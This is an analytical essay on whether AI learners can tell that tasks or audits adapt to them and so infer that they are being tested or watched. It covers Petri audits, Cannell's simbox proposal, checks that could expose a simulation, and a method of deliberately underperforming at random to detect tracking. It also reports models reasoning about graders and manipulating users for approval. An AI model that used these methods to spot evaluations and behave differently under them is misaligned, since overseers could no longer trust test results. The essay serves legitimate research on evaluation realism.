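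Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes cues that belong to the task, such as unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as an obviously planted temptation. Its developers rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible moves before the target sees them. These changes reduced expressed suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Temptations now appeared later and among more routine material, and some targets missed them. Missing a temptation gives a model less reason to suspect a test, but it also makes the test less informative about that model.

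### Adaptive and fixed versions of the same test

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adaptation. In a related experiment, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave auditors records of how the target had behaved on similar tests. The records had no significant effect on realism ratings, and spoken suspicion was mostly at the bottom of the scale with or without them, but the auditors may not have made much use of the information. The records did increase cheating, but a short description of the earlier test, without any records, produced most of the same increase.

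Comparing an ordinary exam with a Petri audit would be misleading, because fixed tests have recognisable features of their own. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on a small model's internal activity to separate exam questions from real user requests. When Devbunova had another model rewrite real requests in an exam format, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. If a model suspected a multiple-choice exam of being a test more often than an adaptive conversation, the format alone could explain the difference.

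Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, a method that replays a record of an AI agent's real work and adds a test request at the end. They report that it comes close to the realism of genuine conversations. The replayed part doesn't respond to the model under test, so a test can look real without adapting throughout. The result could be due to most of the test's content being real.

A yoked control like the one in the infant robot experiment would be more direct. A second copy of a model would receive a replay of the auditor's messages to the first. No study seems to have compared adaptive and fixed versions of the same audit in this way. But a plain replay would soon become incoherent, because the auditor's messages have meanings, unlike a robot's lights and sounds. If only the first copy asked a question, the second would receive an answer that made no sense and might become suspicious.

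A fairer experiment would use two auditors that both answer the target's questions and return consistent tool results. One would work through a list of requests written beforehand, whether the target complied or refused. The other would choose each request based on how the target handled the last one. The researchers would have to match the two sets of audits for detail, length and pressure. If targets were more suspicious of the second auditor, that would be evidence that the adaptation itself made them suspect a test.

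## A proposal to hide the trainer inside a simulated world

A language model can suspect a test partly because it has read about tests. In one sample that OpenAI published, o3 guessed that its training environment might check its answer for certain keywords. Jacob Cannell's essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes raising AI agents without such knowledge, in a simulated world that has no computers. The agents would know nothing of our world, and people outside the simulation would watch how they treated one another.

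### A world without the word "simulation"

Cannell calls such a world a simbox, short for simulation sandbox. Researchers would use it to compare designs for artificial minds by how capable and how altruistic the resulting agents become. Each agent would start out pursuing its own knowledge and power, because Cannell thinks a mind needs a drive like this to learn. As it matured, it should come to care about what other agents want. Researchers could then test in the simbox whether a given design produces that change.

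The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology. Magic would give the agents a difficult puzzle, and a spell could stand in for a doomsday weapon without the agents learning any real physics. In the final test, one agent gains enough power to decide the fate of its world. It can sacrifice its own life to resurrect and empower all the others, or keep permanent power to their detriment.

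Panels of human judges would score the agents' conduct and could read their thoughts. The agents would spend their whole lives inside the simulation, information would generally flow only outwards, and the scores would never reach the agents as a reward. Cannell argues that this avoids the usual problem of agents learning to deceive their graders. Experiments on o3 suggest that it reasoned more about graders because doing so raised its reward. If so, not rewarding agents based on their scores should remove much of the incentive.

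The agents would also lack words for computation and simulation. Cannell suggests that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato. But Plato is an awkward example, because Cannell concedes in a footnote that Plato vaguely anticipated the idea of a simulated world, and that some Gnostics believed in something like it. An agent without the vocabulary might still suspect that it had trainers, even if it couldn't describe them accurately.

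The barrier has other gaps. Cannell allows that people might enter the world as avatars to guide the agents' early training. If an avatar helped struggling agents, they could see a teacher responding to them. The scores also affect which designs researchers keep. No agent learns from its score, but a design whose agents behave well only when they feel watched could still score highly and be kept for the next round.

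### Why a judging god is worse than an escape

Cannell dismisses the idea of agents waking up and hacking their way out of the simulation as bad science fiction, and worries more about their religious beliefs. If an agent believes that life is a test and that a god will reward kindness after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind. The judges then can't tell how it would behave without that belief.

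Suppose altruistic agents help a stranger in 95% of tests and selfish ones in 20%. Seeing an agent help once multiplies the odds that it is altruistic by 0.95/0.20, or about 4.8. If fear of judgement makes selfish agents help 90% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.06, and the test barely distinguishes the two kinds of agent. The judges could look for the real motive in the agent's thoughts, but Cannell expects that doing this for every important decision would take too many resources.

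Human history suggests that such beliefs would be hard to prevent. Cannell notes that many religions include judgement after death, and remarks that our own world, if it is a simbox, seems poorly designed. Greek philosophy and Confucianism suggest that alternatives may be possible. Another option is a religion in which people are judged on something unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for example, believed that one paradise was reserved for people who died by lightning, drowning or certain diseases.

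The belief would also be roughly true, because Cannell proposes storing agents for possible later resurrection and letting some that do well leave the simulation. An agent could therefore learn a fairly accurate belief about its observers from its neighbours' religion, without having detected anything.

### One hundred worlds

The adaptation happens between worlds, and the tasks need not adapt to the agents within any one world. Human-level agents would need so much computer memory that many copies would have to share most of their stored knowledge. Cannell would spread these copies over parallel worlds. A program called the multiverse manager would delete worlds of little use for testing, merge those that had become alike, and branch, or copy, those where agents were learning well and moving quickly towards the final choice.

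Suppose there are 100 worlds, and the challenges in each follow their own course whatever the agents do. In any decade, there is a 20% chance that a world's challenges suit its agents, meaning they are hard enough to teach something but not hopeless. After ten years, the manager keeps the 20 or so worlds where this happened and makes five copies of each. Chance events then make the copies diverge. The manager does the same after the second and third decades.

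| Time since the start | Worlds with only well-suited decades, no manager | The same, just after the manager's cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | 100 |
| 20 years | 4 | 100 |
| 30 years | About 1 | 100 |

An agent that survived the third cut would remember 30 years in which trouble kept arriving just when the agent was ready to learn from it, and might reasonably suspect a teacher. If a teacher inside the world could make 90% of decades suit the agent, the probability of three good decades in a row would be 0.9³, or 73%. With neither a teacher nor a manager, it would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the likelihood ratio would be about 91 in favour of a teacher. But if there is a manager, every agent left after the third cut has such a memory, so the memory is slightly less probable under a teacher than under a manager.

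Survival misled POET's walkers in a similar way, but here whole worlds disappear, so the agent can't compare its life with those of less lucky neighbours. Its challenges suit it even though they don't respond to it, much as a replayed curriculum can suit a new learner. But people are measuring the agents for a purpose, so an agent that correctly found that its challenges weren't responding to it would still be wrong to conclude that nobody was watching.

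Predictions could help the agent more than memories. Under the teacher, the fourth decade has a 90% chance of suiting the agent. Under the manager alone, the chance returns to 20%, because earlier luck doesn't affect what comes next. A bad fourth decade would therefore favour the manager by 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1. A good one would favour the teacher by 4.5 to 1, but only if the agent did the calculation before the next cut, because every agent left after that cut would have had a good fourth decade, with or without a teacher. The prediction would also be of little use if the surviving worlds suited their agents because of something lasting, such as a system of magic with well-spaced difficulties, since those worlds would go on suiting their agents with or without a teacher.

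The agent could also stop practising and see what happened. A teacher would notice the lack of progress and make things easier. The manager would change nothing inside the world, but it might delete the world for being unproductive, which would leave no one in it to learn the result.

Evidence of the manager therefore lies mostly in differences between worlds, which an agent that knows only one world cannot observe. Cannell's design may reveal some of this evidence, because the copies would learn from one another's experiences, which a footnote suggests might reach them as dreams. If an agent dreamed about worlds the manager had since deleted, its dreams would contain many more bad decades than its waking life, though most agents would probably not infer from this that a manager exists.

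The inhabitants would more likely conclude that a god had sent the trials, since a believer in providence would expect a long run of well-timed challenges. The manager also favours worlds that move quickly towards the final choice, so their histories would tend to look like the build-up to a climax. Selection among worlds could thus encourage the belief Cannell most wants to avoid, even though nothing inside any world had responded to anyone.

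### Checks that would expose any simulation

Critics of plans to deceive an AI about its surroundings argue that a sufficiently capable AI would test those surroundings. They mainly criticise a different plan, which would keep a superintelligent AI well behaved in the real world by making it unsure whether it is still in training. They argue that the AI could recognise the real world, which is large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from and contains far more computing power than the AI itself.

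The AI could test the computers it supposedly has access to by having them factor a large number. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product takes an enormous amount of computation. The AI could give those computers such a product, then check their answers by multiplying them together. A small simulation couldn't supply the real factors, so its operators would have to alter the AI's mind to make it believe that the multiplication had worked. The AI could then use the factors throughout its other plans, so that false ones would cause many failures at once. The operators would have to hide each failure, and a more capable AI would have more ways to discover the truth.

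One objection is that correct factors show only that somebody has done the computation. An advanced civilisation might have factored the number long ago and be running the test on historical data. The check can therefore rule out only simulations run with little computing power.

These checks concern simulation in general, so they would work equally well or badly whether the world followed a fixed script or adapted to the AI.

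They are also weaker against simboxes than against the plan they were aimed at. In reply to a reviewer, Cannell explained that a simbox would have its own physics, in which minds are separate from matter and nobody can build a computer. The main plan also doesn't require an agent to leave the simulation and mistake reality for another simulation. Once a design had passed its tests, researchers would use it to train a new agent in the real world. The tested agent would know only its simulated world and have nothing larger to compare it with.

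Another argument applies more directly to simboxes. Our laws of physics may be simple enough to be fundamental, but Minecraft is full of arbitrary details, including signs in English, that point to human makers. A fantasy world designed by writers would be full of such details too. Years before the simbox essay, Cannell had argued nearly the opposite, that for a mind that had seen only Pac-Man, the simplest explanation would be the game's rules, and adding a universe with physicists and programmers would complicate it needlessly.

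Both arguments could be right about their own examples. Pac-Man's rules are short, but a world with its own languages, gods and spells might take so much information to describe that a simple universe whose inhabitants built it would be the shorter explanation. The agent could reach that explanation only if it had some idea that simple laws can give rise to minds that build worlds, and a simbox is designed to withhold the science behind that idea.

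Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* imagines how far capable minds might get with very little data. Its characters receive a stream of bits, search it for structure and devise new theories of physics to explain it. Cannell accepts that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outside world from one short lifetime, but estimates that this would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation, an amount the operators would notice. The story is consistent with that estimate, since its characters make progress only by combining the work of statisticians, cryptographers, physicists and computer scientists, whose training a lone agent in a village would lack.

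Keeping agents ignorant also has drawbacks. One critic objected that researchers who can't use the internet as training data would have to recreate, inside the simulation, the long process that produced human knowledge. Cannell replied that the agents would learn as people do, from perhaps 20 years of experience, with many copies learning in parallel. Cannell added that since researchers already develop agents in game worlds, the only extra work would be one final training run outside. This reply depends on game worlds being the route to human-level AI. In 2022 Cannell doubted that transformers, the networks behind most language models, would reach that level in their existing form, but the leading systems still learn from vast amounts of human writing and would bring that knowledge into a simbox.

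A simpler world may also be a worse test. The reviewer pointed out that a village might be big enough to expose a psychopath but too small to show how an agent treats outsiders, and that an agent with little to gain in its world might be less ambitious there than in ours.

### Worlds that react to suspicion

Another critic expected any curious, capable agent to find bugs in its world, as people do in games. The hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride on boxes had already exploited a flaw in their world's physics, without needing to know it was a flaw. Cannell replied to the critic that early simboxes would not run for enough generations to have a scientific revolution, and that more advanced ones could detect anomalies, correct them and, in the worst case, rewind time.

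Rewinding the simulation whenever an agent notices a glitch would make the world adapt to the agent, because what happens next would depend on what the agent noticed. Suppose 60% of agents in an ordinary simulation notice a glitch, and nobody in the real world ever does. Never noticing a glitch would then favour reality by 1/0.4, or 2.5 to 1. If the operators rewind, every agent remembers a life without glitches, and the ratio falls to 1.

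As with Petri's undo feature, rewinding whenever an agent voices a suspicion may only select for versions in which the agent keeps quiet about it. Judges who read the agent's thoughts would be more likely to notice unspoken suspicion, if they had the resources to read enough of them.

One of the critics' checks also depends on responsiveness, but it treats an intelligent response as evidence that the world is real. Suppose a superintelligent AI makes some very clever stock trades, and within a day people make a billion trades in reaction. A simulation could easily generate a billion foolish trades, but it would have far more trouble generating a billion that respond to the AI's strategy as intelligently as people would.

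An agent in a simbox could try the same check by starting a new trade or cult and watching how the population reacted. Many of its neighbours might be background characters produced by the simulation engine, and their reactions might be too simple or too similar. But people can't tell a real stock market from a fake one until they have studied real ones, and this agent would never have encountered another society.

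## Adaptive against fixed tasks: weighing the evidence

People would be watching the agents in a simbox even if nothing in it responded to what the agents did. In hide-and-seek, an agent's rivals respond closely to its behavior, but this isn't evidence of anyone outside the arena. Most of the cases so far have a reasonable explanation that involves no observer.

| Case | What responds to the learner | What the learner could notice | Best explanation without an observer |
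|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mazes | Nothing | Rising success on the same mazes | An unresponsive world |
| PAIRED | A maze-building network, through training on past regret | Mazes that get harder over time | A timetable |
| Learnability-based selection | A formula applied to success rates | Success near one half on ever harder mazes | An equally matched rival |
| POET | A score band and contests between walkers | New courses that are never very easy | Survival of walkers that suit their courses |
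| Hide-and-seek | The other team | Opponents that overcome each new defence | The other team |
| Craftax levels by a language model | A model that reads success rates | Help that disappears after success | Resources that run out, though this fits poorly |
| AdA in XLand | A program that acts between tasks | Nothing, because its memory is empty by then | A fixed set of tasks |
| Learning progress | A selection rule, inside or outside the learner | Tasks that change when progress stops | The learner's own choices |
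| Language models in training | Filters and difficulty levels | At most a trace in the weights | A syllabus that runs from easy to hard |
| Language models in an audit | An auditor that reads each reply | Messages that fit its replies | An ordinary user |
| Simbox | A program that copies and deletes worlds | A long run of well-timed challenges | Luck |

Several of these explanations are false, such as those that treat an auditor as an ordinary user or a formula as a rival. They still weaken the evidence for an observer, because the learner's experience would be much the same if they were true.

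### A calculation with three hypotheses

Suppose a learner finds that its tasks vary with its performance, and considers three hypotheses: an observer is measuring it and acting on the results, a blind process is responding to it, or its world does not respond to it at all. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of tracking if true | Product | Probability after tracking |
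|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 1% | 0.8 | 0.0080 | 2.7% |
| Blind responsive process | 30% | 0.9 | 0.2700 | 92.5% |
| Unresponsive world | 69% | 0.02 | 0.0138 | 4.7% |

The final column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.2918. The observer gets 0.8 rather than 1 because an observer might use a fixed task set, and the unresponsive world gets 0.02 rather than 0 because a timetable might match the learner's pace by luck.

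Tracking is 40 times as probable with an observer as in an unresponsive world, but seeing it raises the observer's probability only from 1% to 2.7%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to the blind process, which started out 30 times as probable as the observer and makes tracking slightly more likely. More of the same evidence doesn't raise the observer's probability, which falls to 2.6% after a second, independent observation of tracking.

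The result changes if blind responsive processes are rare. Suppose their prior probability is 0.1% and that of an unresponsive world is 98.9%. One observation of tracking then raises the probability of an observer to 28%, and a second raises it to 84%.

A fixed task set can also provide evidence of an observer if it has marks of authorship. Suppose the walls of some mazes spell out words, and the learner can read. If such marks have probability 0.5 given an observer and 0.01 under each of the other hypotheses, seeing them once in a single maze raises the probability of an observer from the original 1% to 34%.

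This 34% does not include evidence about whether the tasks track the learner. The next table combines the two kinds of evidence, treating them as independent under each hypothesis.

| What the learner has found | Observer, if blind processes start at 30% | Observer, if they start at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Tracking | 2.7% | 28% |
| Marks of authorship, tracking unknown | 34% | 34% |
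| Marks of authorship, no tracking | 12% | 9% |
| Marks of authorship and tracking | 58% | 95% |

With the original starting probabilities, an observer is about ten times as probable if the learner finds tracking as it is if the learner finds none, but the probability is still small. Marks of authorship are much stronger evidence. Tracking becomes valuable evidence once something else has made a blind process unlikely, as when a learner finds words in the walls as well as mazes that adapt to its progress.

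### What the ranking depends on

Someone who thinks adaptive tasks are better evidence can argue that 30% is far too high for most machine learners. The blind processes in the earlier examples involve things that compete, reproduce or run out, but a solitary maze-solver encounters none of these. If such processes are rare, each new instance of tracking is evidence against an unresponsive world, while a fixed set of mazes offers no comparable way to keep gathering evidence. Some responses, such as the Craftax bonus that depended on results in another game, are also hard to attribute to a blind process.

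But a learner that has never met anything responsive has no more reason to give an observer a starting probability of 1% than to give a blind process 30%. If both start at 0.1%, two observations of tracking raise the probability of an observer only to 35%, and further observations can't raise it above about 41%. Marks of authorship avoid this problem because a blind process is no more likely to produce them when it responds to the learner. Noticing them also requires no memory of earlier tasks, so a language model could recognise an exam from a single question.

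The case for marks also has a weakness, because marks are evidence of a maker, and a maker need not measure anything. The 34% assumes that unresponsive worlds with makers are very rare. Suppose instead that one in ten unresponsive worlds has a maker who leaves such marks half the time but never looks at the learner. The probability of marks in an unresponsive world is then about 0.06, and the probability of an observer falls from 34% to 10%.

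Adaptive tasks are better evidence of an observer than fixed tasks if neither set shows signs that someone made it. If the fixed tasks do show such signs, the comparison depends mainly on how common observers are relative to processes that respond to the learner with no observer involved, how often someone makes tasks without observing the learner, and whether the learner can recognise the signs. A maze-solving learner may have no basis for judging any of these.

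### Testing by varying performance

A learner could actively test whether it is being tracked by sometimes performing below its best and watching whether later tasks change. Like Movellan's contingency detector, it would need trials with good performances as well as poor ones.

Ordinary failures are less informative than deliberate ones. Suppose a fixed timetable alternates ten hard mazes with ten easy ones. The learner fails mostly in the hard stretches, and an easy stretch always follows, so its failures predict easier mazes even though they don't cause them. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, analyse the same problem for systems whose predictions may influence what they predict, such as a forecast of bankruptcy that leads a bank to refuse a loan. They solve it by assigning predictions at random, so that nothing about the applicant determines the prediction.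 A learner could likewise decide at random whether to do its best on a given task.

They also derive how many trials the test needs. Applied to a learner, let a be the probability that the next task is easier after a poor performance, and b the same probability after a good one. The number of trials of each kind is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

for a test at the usual 5% significance level. If a is 70% and b is 30%, N is 12. It rises to 192 for 55% and 45%, and to about 4,800 for 51% and 49%. At these sizes the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so a learner would need about twice as many trials to detect the dependence four times out of five. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for cases where the available trials are too few. Even the extended memory in the AdA experiments, which could hold 24 tasks, would barely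 cover the easiest of these examples.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a test that alternates in blocks. A predictor receives a stream of examples and splits them into two groups by the value of one feature. It predicts 1 for one group and 0 for the other, regardless of the right answers, and swaps the predictions every 1,000 examples. If its predictions influence the stream, the mix of examples should shift with the swaps.

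In one set of simulations, examples became rarer when the predictor gave them the expected label. The test detected this influence in all 50 runs at one strength and in half the runs at a tenth of that strength. It gave false positives in 10% of runs without any influence. A positive result would therefore multiply the odds of an influence by about 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. At a hundredth of the original strength, the test detected the influence in 4% of runs, which is below its false positive rate.

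The researchers also found that the test worked much less well when an ordinary predictive model handled some of the examples and steered the stream towards a stable state, because a stable stream has no changes to detect. An adaptive teacher that has settled at a steady success rate could present a similar problem, so the learner would have to disturb that balance to learn anything. If the stream happens to drift in time with the swaps, the drift can look like a response. Making the swaps at random times would make this less likely.

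### Reading the difficulty of a task

All of these tests assume that the learner can tell an easier task from a harder one. Evidence from computerised exams suggests this can be difficult even for people who know their tasks are adapting. In an adaptive exam, a right answer typically brings a harder question and a wrong answer an easier one, so someone who noticed an easier question could infer that the previous answer was wrong and change it. *The Accuracy of Examinee Judgments of Relative Item Difficulty* (Wise, 1997) reports that undergraduates in two studies, of 77 and 62 people, were not very good at judging which questions were harder. In a third study, with 243 statistics students, using the changes in difficulty to revise only guessed answers raised scores slightly on average, but applying the method to every pair of consecutive questions lowered them.

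Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (2002), in *Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, taught some people strategies of this kind before an adaptive vocabulary test. They gained less from reviewing their answers than people who reviewed in the ordinary way, largely because they misjudged how hard the questions were. Using these strategies on an exam requires more accuracy than testing for tracking does, because each judgment has to be right about a particular answer. A learner testing only whether its tasks respond to its performance could average over many poor judgments, but it would need more trials and would have to know what makes its tasks hard.

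In reinforcement learning, performing badly also usually earns less reward, so training discourages it unless the learner gains enough from what happens later. A positive result would still be evidence only of dependence, since rivals respond to changes in performance too.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Research on online learning, where an algorithm has to keep acting as its data arrive, helps establish what a test like this could detect in principle. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) studies a game between a player and an adversary. In each round, the player chooses an action and sees only that action's loss, a number from 0 to 1. The loss depends only on the round and the current action if the adversary is oblivious, but may depend on everything the player has done so far if the adversary is adaptive. A memory-bounded adversary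 is in between, with losses that depend only on the current action and the m actions before it.

A fixed task set resembles the oblivious adversary, and an adaptive curriculum resembles the adaptive one. Arora and colleagues ask how well a player can do, but their examples also bear on whether the player can tell which adversary it faces. One of their adversaries responds only to the player's first action. The loss in every later round is 1 if that action is the one the adversary has singled out, and 0 otherwise. The player's later actions don't affect the losses, so no later experiment could distinguish this adversary from an oblivious one that had fixed the same losses in advance. A curriculum that depended on one early measurement and then followed a set plan would be equally hard to distinguish from a fixed task set.

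Another of their adversaries copies the calculations of a standard learning algorithm, EXP3, and sets the loss of each action to the probability that the algorithm will choose it. The actions the algorithm favours get higher losses, so it ends up choosing all actions about equally often, with about the same loss for each. To a player using EXP3, this looks like a world where the choice of action doesn't matter. But if the player always chose the same action, its average loss would fall towards zero. The player can detect the adversary's response only by departing from its usual way of learning.

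A player can run repeated tests against an adversary with bounded memory. If the adversary remembers m rounds, the player can repeat one action for more than m rounds, so that its earlier actions no longer have any influence. It can then repeat another action for as long and compare the two. Arora and colleagues use blocks of this kind to adapt ordinary learning algorithms to memory-bounded adversaries. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the player's total shortfall from the best constant action grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall goes to zero against an adversary with unlimited memory.

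Even a positive test isn't conclusive, because an oblivious adversary could have fixed any particular sequence of losses in advance. The learner can make this explanation improbable by choosing at random. Suppose it tosses a coin before each of 20 tasks to decide whether to do its best, and the next task is always harder if it did and easier if it didn't. Any sequence of harder and easier tasks fixed beforehand would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 tosses.

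In the paper's formal definition, even an adaptive adversary chooses all its loss functions before the game begins, and those functions take the player's actions as inputs. Someone could therefore plan every response to a learner in advance and pay no attention to the learner during training.

### Learners that influence their own data

A learner can exploit the link between its behaviour and its later data without ever testing for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action. The reward depends on both actions:

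| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 but adds 1 to the next reward. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the immediate reward, so it should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which here regularly replaced the weakest fifth of the learners with copies of the strongest fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Those that had cooperated tended to be doing better when the program compared learners, so it copied them.

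Each policy in this experiment was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so it could not represent beliefs about the future or about anything outside the game. The selection process favoured cooperation because of its benefits, and the learner inherited the behaviour. A learner can therefore steer its own tasks without representing the fact that they depend on it.

The effect also appeared without population-based training. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although again only immediate rewards counted. Because it usually repeated its previous action, most of its records of cooperating came from steps right after it had cooperated, which made cooperation look better than it was.

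A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to predict two random quantities, and deliberately predicting one poorly made the other less variable at the next step. Ordinary training produced good predictions, but population-based training often produced learners that predicted one quantity poorly to make the other easier to predict at the next step.

Krueger and colleagues then tried to remove the benefit by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whatever a learner did to its environment helped or harmed the next learner to arrive. This reduced the behaviour almost to its original level in both tests, although one combination of small populations and frequent comparisons still produced up to 20% cooperation. Rotation did not work in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed users' interests and which users stayed. There,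 population-based training improved predictions faster but also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users sooner. These changes were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the training method can increase them, but not how large they would be in a real news service.

Later researchers have studied similar feedback under the name "performative prediction". In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, in which a predictor fits the world better, from steering, in which it moves the world towards its predictions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that language models trained to win users' approval could learn to manipulate them to get it. The models' private reasoning often gave distorted justifications for behaviour that training had rewarded, and only some of it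 looked like strategic planning. As in the prisoner's dilemma result, a learner can come to influence its feedback without a clear plan to do so.

Two papers bear on how well a learner could understand its own influence. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, identify a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse data that change partly because of the predictor and partly for unrelated reasons. A learner would face such data if its teacher combined an adaptive rule with a timetable. It could then be right that its tasks were responding to it but overestimate how much.

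### Hiding the signal and what it costs

Designers who didn't want a learner to notice its teacher could weaken the evidence by, for example, preparing the curriculum beforehand or replaying one from an earlier learner. The AGAIN experiments suggest that this can do little harm to learning if the two learners are alike, but it can do a lot when no suitable curriculum exists. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) gives an example in which one language model, the proposer, writes questions for another, the solver. When the researchers stopped training the proposer, its questions stopped becoming harder or more varied, and the solver soon stopped improving.

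Keeping the proposer adaptive also has drawbacks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a version in which the proposer earns reward for questions that are hard for the current solver, so what counts as hard changes each time the solver learns. *DARC* (2026) reproduced an earlier system of this type and found that difficulty rose and fell irregularly across successive versions of the two models. This instability can unintentionally hide the signs of adaptation from a solver that predicts steadily harder questions.

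Mixing in random tasks weakens the signal by a predictable amount. Suppose the next task is easier 70% of the time after a poor performance and 30% of the time after a good one. Replacing half of the adaptive tasks with random ones, equally likely to be easier or harder, changes these figures to 60% and 40%. This halves the gap, so the learner needs 48 trials of each kind instead of 12 to detect it. Rutherford and colleagues tested how such mixtures affect learning. Their simulated wheeled robot did better with fewer random layouts, but in standard grid mazes an even mix did slightly better than selected mazes alone. Random tasks can make a teacher harder to detect without making the learner do worse, at least in some settings.

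A teacher that updates its selection of tasks less often would also be harder to detect, because the learner would have to remember its own results for longer before the tasks changed. Rutherford and colleagues found that longer gaps between updates reduced performance but saved computing time.

The most drastic option is to stop adapting tasks altogether. On simulated physics tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared prioritized level replay with random tasks from a fixed distribution. After two billion steps, the learners with adaptive replay earned higher returns, but their updates were larger, their internal representations of different situations were more alike, and their predictions ranked attempts less accurately by how well they would go. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't conclude that adaptation caused these problems, but a fixed task set may have advantages that partly make up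 for slower learning.

Clearing the learner's memory between tasks, as in AdA, prevents the comparison without changing the curriculum. This may have little downside if the tasks are unrelated, but the downside is greater for an agent that is supposed to use what it learned on one task in the next.

None of these measures removes marks of authorship. In the illustrative calculation with blind processes at 30%, a learner that has found such marks but can't check for tracking still assigns the observer a probability of 34%, compared with 58% if it could detect the tracking.
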